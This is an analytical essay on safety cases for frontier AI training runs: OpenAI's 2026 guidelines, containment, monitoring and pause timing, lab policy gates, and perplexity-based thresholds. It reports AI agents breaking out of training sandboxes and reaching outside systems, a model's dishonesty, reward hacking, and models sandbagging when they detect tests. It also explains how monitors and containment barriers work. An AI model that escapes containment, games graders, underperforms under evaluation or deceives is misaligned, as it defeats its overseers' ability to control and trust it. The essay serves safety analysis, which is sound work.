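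A failure of each kind occurred in September. When the agent queried the chatbot, that was a failure of run safety, regardless of what model the run would have produced. GPT-6.1 Astra was a failure of result safety that OpenAI's tests caught before release, and nothing in the published account suggests that its training run harmed anybody. Stronger containment would have helped with the chatbot incident but not with GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty.

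### OpenAI's guidelines for training

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

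The technical safeguards fall into three groups. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes them as follows:

- Alignment training: agents and people check the training tasks for flaws that would reward cheating, and graders penalise models that exploit the test environment. Developers track how often a model recognises that it is in a test and set levels at which they would stop. Automated graders don't see the model's written reasoning, so training does not teach the model to disguise it.
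- Containment: developers secure both the sandbox and the infrastructure around it, and let checkpoints from frontier runs try to break out. They also store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can change afterwards.
- Monitoring: a live system looks for misaligned actions, alerts a person on call and can pause the run automatically.

Containment and monitoring mainly support the safety of the run. Alignment training supports the safety of both the run and the trained model, because a model that has learned not to cheat is less likely to break out during the run and less likely to cheat its users later. One of OpenAI's operational recommendations also connects the two. The developer should be able to identify everything that a misaligned model was later used for, such as generating training data or grading other models, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese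 technology site IT之家. Otherwise, a fault in one run could spread to the results of other runs that looked safe.

#### Vetoes and dissent

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by Bu Shuqing, is in Chinese and gives the fullest account of how OpenAI would make decisions. A colleague of the people who wrote the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. The leader responsible for the run also answers for the safety case in performance reviews. If somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company has to start a plan for pausing every affected run.

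Letting any one reviewer veto a training run is stricter than deciding by majority vote. Suppose a safety case has a fatal flaw and each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of noticing it. If they judge independently, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one notices the flaw, but only a 50% chance that a majority does. The gain shrinks if all three rely on the same document from the team that wants the run to go ahead, which is why the dissenting report matters.

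A dissenting report is useful only if its author feels free to write it. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, published an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Jasmine Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI replied that an investigation had found a significant breach of trust in how the three handled sensitive information, and that the decision had nothing to do with their raising concerns. Outsiders can't settle who is right, but even if OpenAI's account is correct, a safety case that relies on internal dissent also has to show that employees still dissent.

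#### How quickly a pause takes effect

Under the guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI had already given its own time limits in August. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

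An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first detects something. That is much better than in July, when the company noticed the intrusion six days after it had ended. But an hour is still slow for software, since Knight Capital's loss took only 45 minutes.

Sensitive monitors also take up staff time. If a run has ten million attempts and the monitor wrongly flags 1 in 10,000, staff have to examine 1,000 false alarms. At 30 minutes each, that takes 500 hours, and people who have dismissed hundreds of false alarms may well dismiss a real one.

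#### How much harm a run may do

A safety case for a training run needs a bound, like any other guarantee, and commentators disagree about what it should be. thezvi quotes Sean Heelan, who criticises OpenAI for assuming that RL must happen and then trying to minimise incidents. He thinks a company may train by RL only if it can guarantee not to interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses, and that if this is hard, it is the laboratory's problem.

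thezvi would accept some expected interference as long as the possible damage is limited to an amount that OpenAI can pay and OpenAI does pay it. If a run might wreck the internet, he considers that a very different matter. His position is more workable, because no developer can show that the chance of interference is exactly zero. But it requires an upper limit on the damage, and OpenAI could not have derived one in July from the tasks it had set, because the agents went far beyond those tasks. A limit would have to come from what the agents could reach. With a wall that reliably separates the run from the internet, the possible damage is mostly to the developer's own systems.

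He also wants to change the definition of an incident so that an attempt counts as soon as the model intends it, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. Like the shuttle company's near misses, attempts would expose a wrong assumption in the safety case sooner than successful escapes would.

### From the sandbox to the public

According to The Indian Express, the September guidelines cover only RL training, not deployment inside or outside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, covers both kinds of deployment. It distinguishes between research, internal deployment to OpenAI's employees and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

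During research, OpenAI does not yet rely on the model's good behaviour, so it depends mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. In effect, its argument for run safety allows for the possibility that the model is hostile. Once people use the model for practical work, it needs wider access, and its alignment and the controls in the surrounding software become more important. OpenAI's argument for result safety in effect relies on evidence that the model isn't hostile.

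OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models only if they have no live internet access. Virtual machines separate the model's work from the underlying computer, and outer barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI continuously tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from.

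Those tests lag behind the training run. The strongest model available today can test the barriers only against today's abilities, but the run is meant to produce a stronger model. Repeating the test with each new checkpoint shortens the lag but doesn't remove it. The checkpoint may also detect the test and underperform, which is again the problem of evaluation awareness.

Isolation also makes result safety harder to show. A model trained without access to the live internet first gets it during internal deployment, so its behaviour in training is weaker evidence of how it will behave there. Developers can narrow the gap by giving the model stored copies of web pages during training, but these don't respond to the model's actions. Internal deployment therefore has to serve as a further test, with its own limits on what the model can access.

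### Where developers place the gate

Before 2026, developers' published policies already provided for halting development partway through. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early survey of three such policies, found that they set conditions for halting both development and deployment, and that evaluations typically took place during training and before and after deployment. The policies differed in what would trigger a halt.

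OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, has two capability thresholds. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical capability could create new ones. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, which the *Preparedness Framework* requires "irrespective of deployment plans".

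The July incident exposed a weakness in this arrangement. The threshold can't trigger anything until someone measures the capability, and in July the harm happened during the measurement. The founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading the models had already reached the Critical level. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's specific questions about this. On 7 August, it concluded that a different model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, and applied its strictest security to work involving Astra without waiting for certainty. Applying safeguards first is better because a developer that treats each new model as Critical until tests show otherwise has them in place when the tests begin.

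OpenAI's legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, applies its risk assessments to external deployments, and to internal ones only in some cases, where a model might circumvent oversight. The duty to document a run before it continues therefore comes from OpenAI's own guidelines, which the company can change.

Anthropic's 2025 policy required an "affirmative case" about models that might pursue misaligned goals. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), the case had to identify the most immediate risks and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with a version built around Risk Reports, and Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. A Risk Report can cover models in training as well as those on sale, but without that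 pledge, a report of serious danger doesn't by itself oblige the company to stop a training run.

Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous capability. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, when a model reaches an alert threshold, the company prepares a response plan for its governance bodies to approve. In September 2025, the company extended its safety case reviews from external releases to large-scale internal use of models with advanced abilities in AI research. A review before internal use comes earlier than one before release, but still after the training run that produced the model.

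| Developer and policy | What triggers the gate | What the gate controls |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, High | A measured capability | Deployment |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, Critical | A measured capability | Deployment and further development |
| OpenAI, guidelines of September 2026 | The start or continuation of a frontier RL run | The run itself |
| Google DeepMind, since September 2025 | A dangerous capability level | External release and some large-scale internal use |

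Only the September guidelines apply before anyone knows what the model can do. They are also the least settled of these commitments, because OpenAI is still implementing them and expects to revise them.

### Shared thresholds and their yardstick

A developer that stops while its competitors continue may lose its lead without making the world safer. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits for the whole industry. Their post, *People must remain in control of the future*, says that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that OpenAI often has to make safety decisions without knowing what standards other laboratories follow. Under the proposal, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing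 each capability threshold. The test at the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what the models do, because this has become harder as models have grown more capable.

The proposed yardstick is perplexity, used together with other evaluations. It measures how well a model predicts the next token in text that was not in its training data. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's figures on 22 November, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises them. The figures are logarithms of perplexity, so they measure the same kind of loss as the token-level bounds discussed earlier. If they are in nats per token, they correspond to these typical probabilities for the correct next token:

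| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What appeared around this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Not yet known |

Perplexity changes smoothly while abilities appear in jumps, and Pachocki says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level. A limit on perplexity can therefore mark a point where everybody stops to check whether their monitors still work, but not the point at which models become dangerous.

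Unlike the computation thresholds in current laws, a limit on perplexity would still apply to a model trained more efficiently, with less computation. But Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to the TechCrunch report relayed by Infocom. The values also come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

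Perplexity suits pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The September guidelines apply to RL, the later stage in which it learns to act. Together, the two proposals would cover most of a frontier model's training. A limit on perplexity alone would let a developer use RL to turn a model just within the limit into a far more capable agent.

Anthropic told TechCrunch that it had decided, independently of any safety incident, to delay pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks. Without a common standard, outsiders cannot tell whether six weeks was enough or what had to be true before the company started again.

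### The design decisions left out

By the standards of engineers who write safety cases for aircraft and power stations, a gate before each training run comes rather late. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, notes that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. In that tradition, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until they take the system out of service. The paper argues that safety cases for frontier AI instead justify a release after the fact. The developer examines a finished model, finds nothing seriously wrong and concludes that it is safe to deploy.

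They compare this with aircraft engines. Manufacturers test engines, for example against bird strikes, but an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash doesn't replace them. Testing an AI model at release is likewise too late to change earlier decisions. Those decisions could include changing pretraining so that the model learns less about biological and chemical weapons. Managers might also have to decide whether to adopt a new architecture that performs better but whose reasoning people can no longer read.

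The Hugging Face incident supports this criticism. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses "difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its explanation of the events. If an agent can earn some credit for reporting that it judges a task impossible, it has less reason to cheat. Developers decide whether to offer this option when they build the training tasks, and inspecting the finished model would not show whether they had considered it.

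OpenAI's guidelines address part of the criticism, since checking training tasks and hiding the model's reasoning from graders are design decisions. But Feakins and colleagues also object to dividing the argument into a separate case for each stage, because decisions at one stage affect the others. A case that begins with RL, for example, takes the architecture and the pretraining data as given.

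There are good reasons to concentrate on deployment. Clymer and colleagues limited their framework to deployment decisions, although they noted that developers could adapt it to decisions about continuing a training run. At deployment, the weights are fixed, and the developer can state which tools the model has and who will use it. Before training, nobody knows what the model will be able to do, so a claim about its safety in use would be vague. The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case shows that a claim is worth little when it is unclear what the claim covers. Good design decisions made before training are also only process evidence.

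This defence works for result safety but not for run safety, because a training run has definite conditions. It uses a known cluster and a known set of tools, and it has a start and an end. A developer can state before the run that no agent will reach the internet, and then try to disprove it. For result safety, design evidence still has a role alongside the final test, as it does for Britain's nuclear regulator.

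Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in METR's investigation of the July incident, has more basic doubts. Feakins and colleagues report that he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers would do better to concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone who has to argue that a run is safe, rather than just estimate its risk, has a conclusion to defend, so they will look for support and may stop looking once the argument is convincing.

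Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt has described a known way of doing safety cases badly. Engineers call it "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company had already decided. They say a good safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development. This describes good practice fairly, but it doesn't answer the worry about a company that has already paid for the computers and whose competitors are still training. Under Greenblatt's alternative, somebody still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough for the run to go ahead, and without a written argument others can't check their reasoning.

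Outside assessors can reduce the pressure to reach a particular conclusion. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose first assessments are meant to complement its safety cases, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research is placing a team of six in the company for four months to examine four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' safeguards.
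2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about doing it, monitors would detect the reasoning.

The list combines evidence about the training procedure, the trained model and the system in use, so a weakness in one kind of evidence does not necessarily invalidate the whole assessment. For example, if the tests fail to elicit subversion because the model recognises that it is being tested, the records of training and internal use may still reveal it.

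thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had pledged in September. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors can establish it independently. OpenAI may also ask for confidential information to be removed, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The assessors may state which questions they could not answer and how any redactions affect their conclusions.
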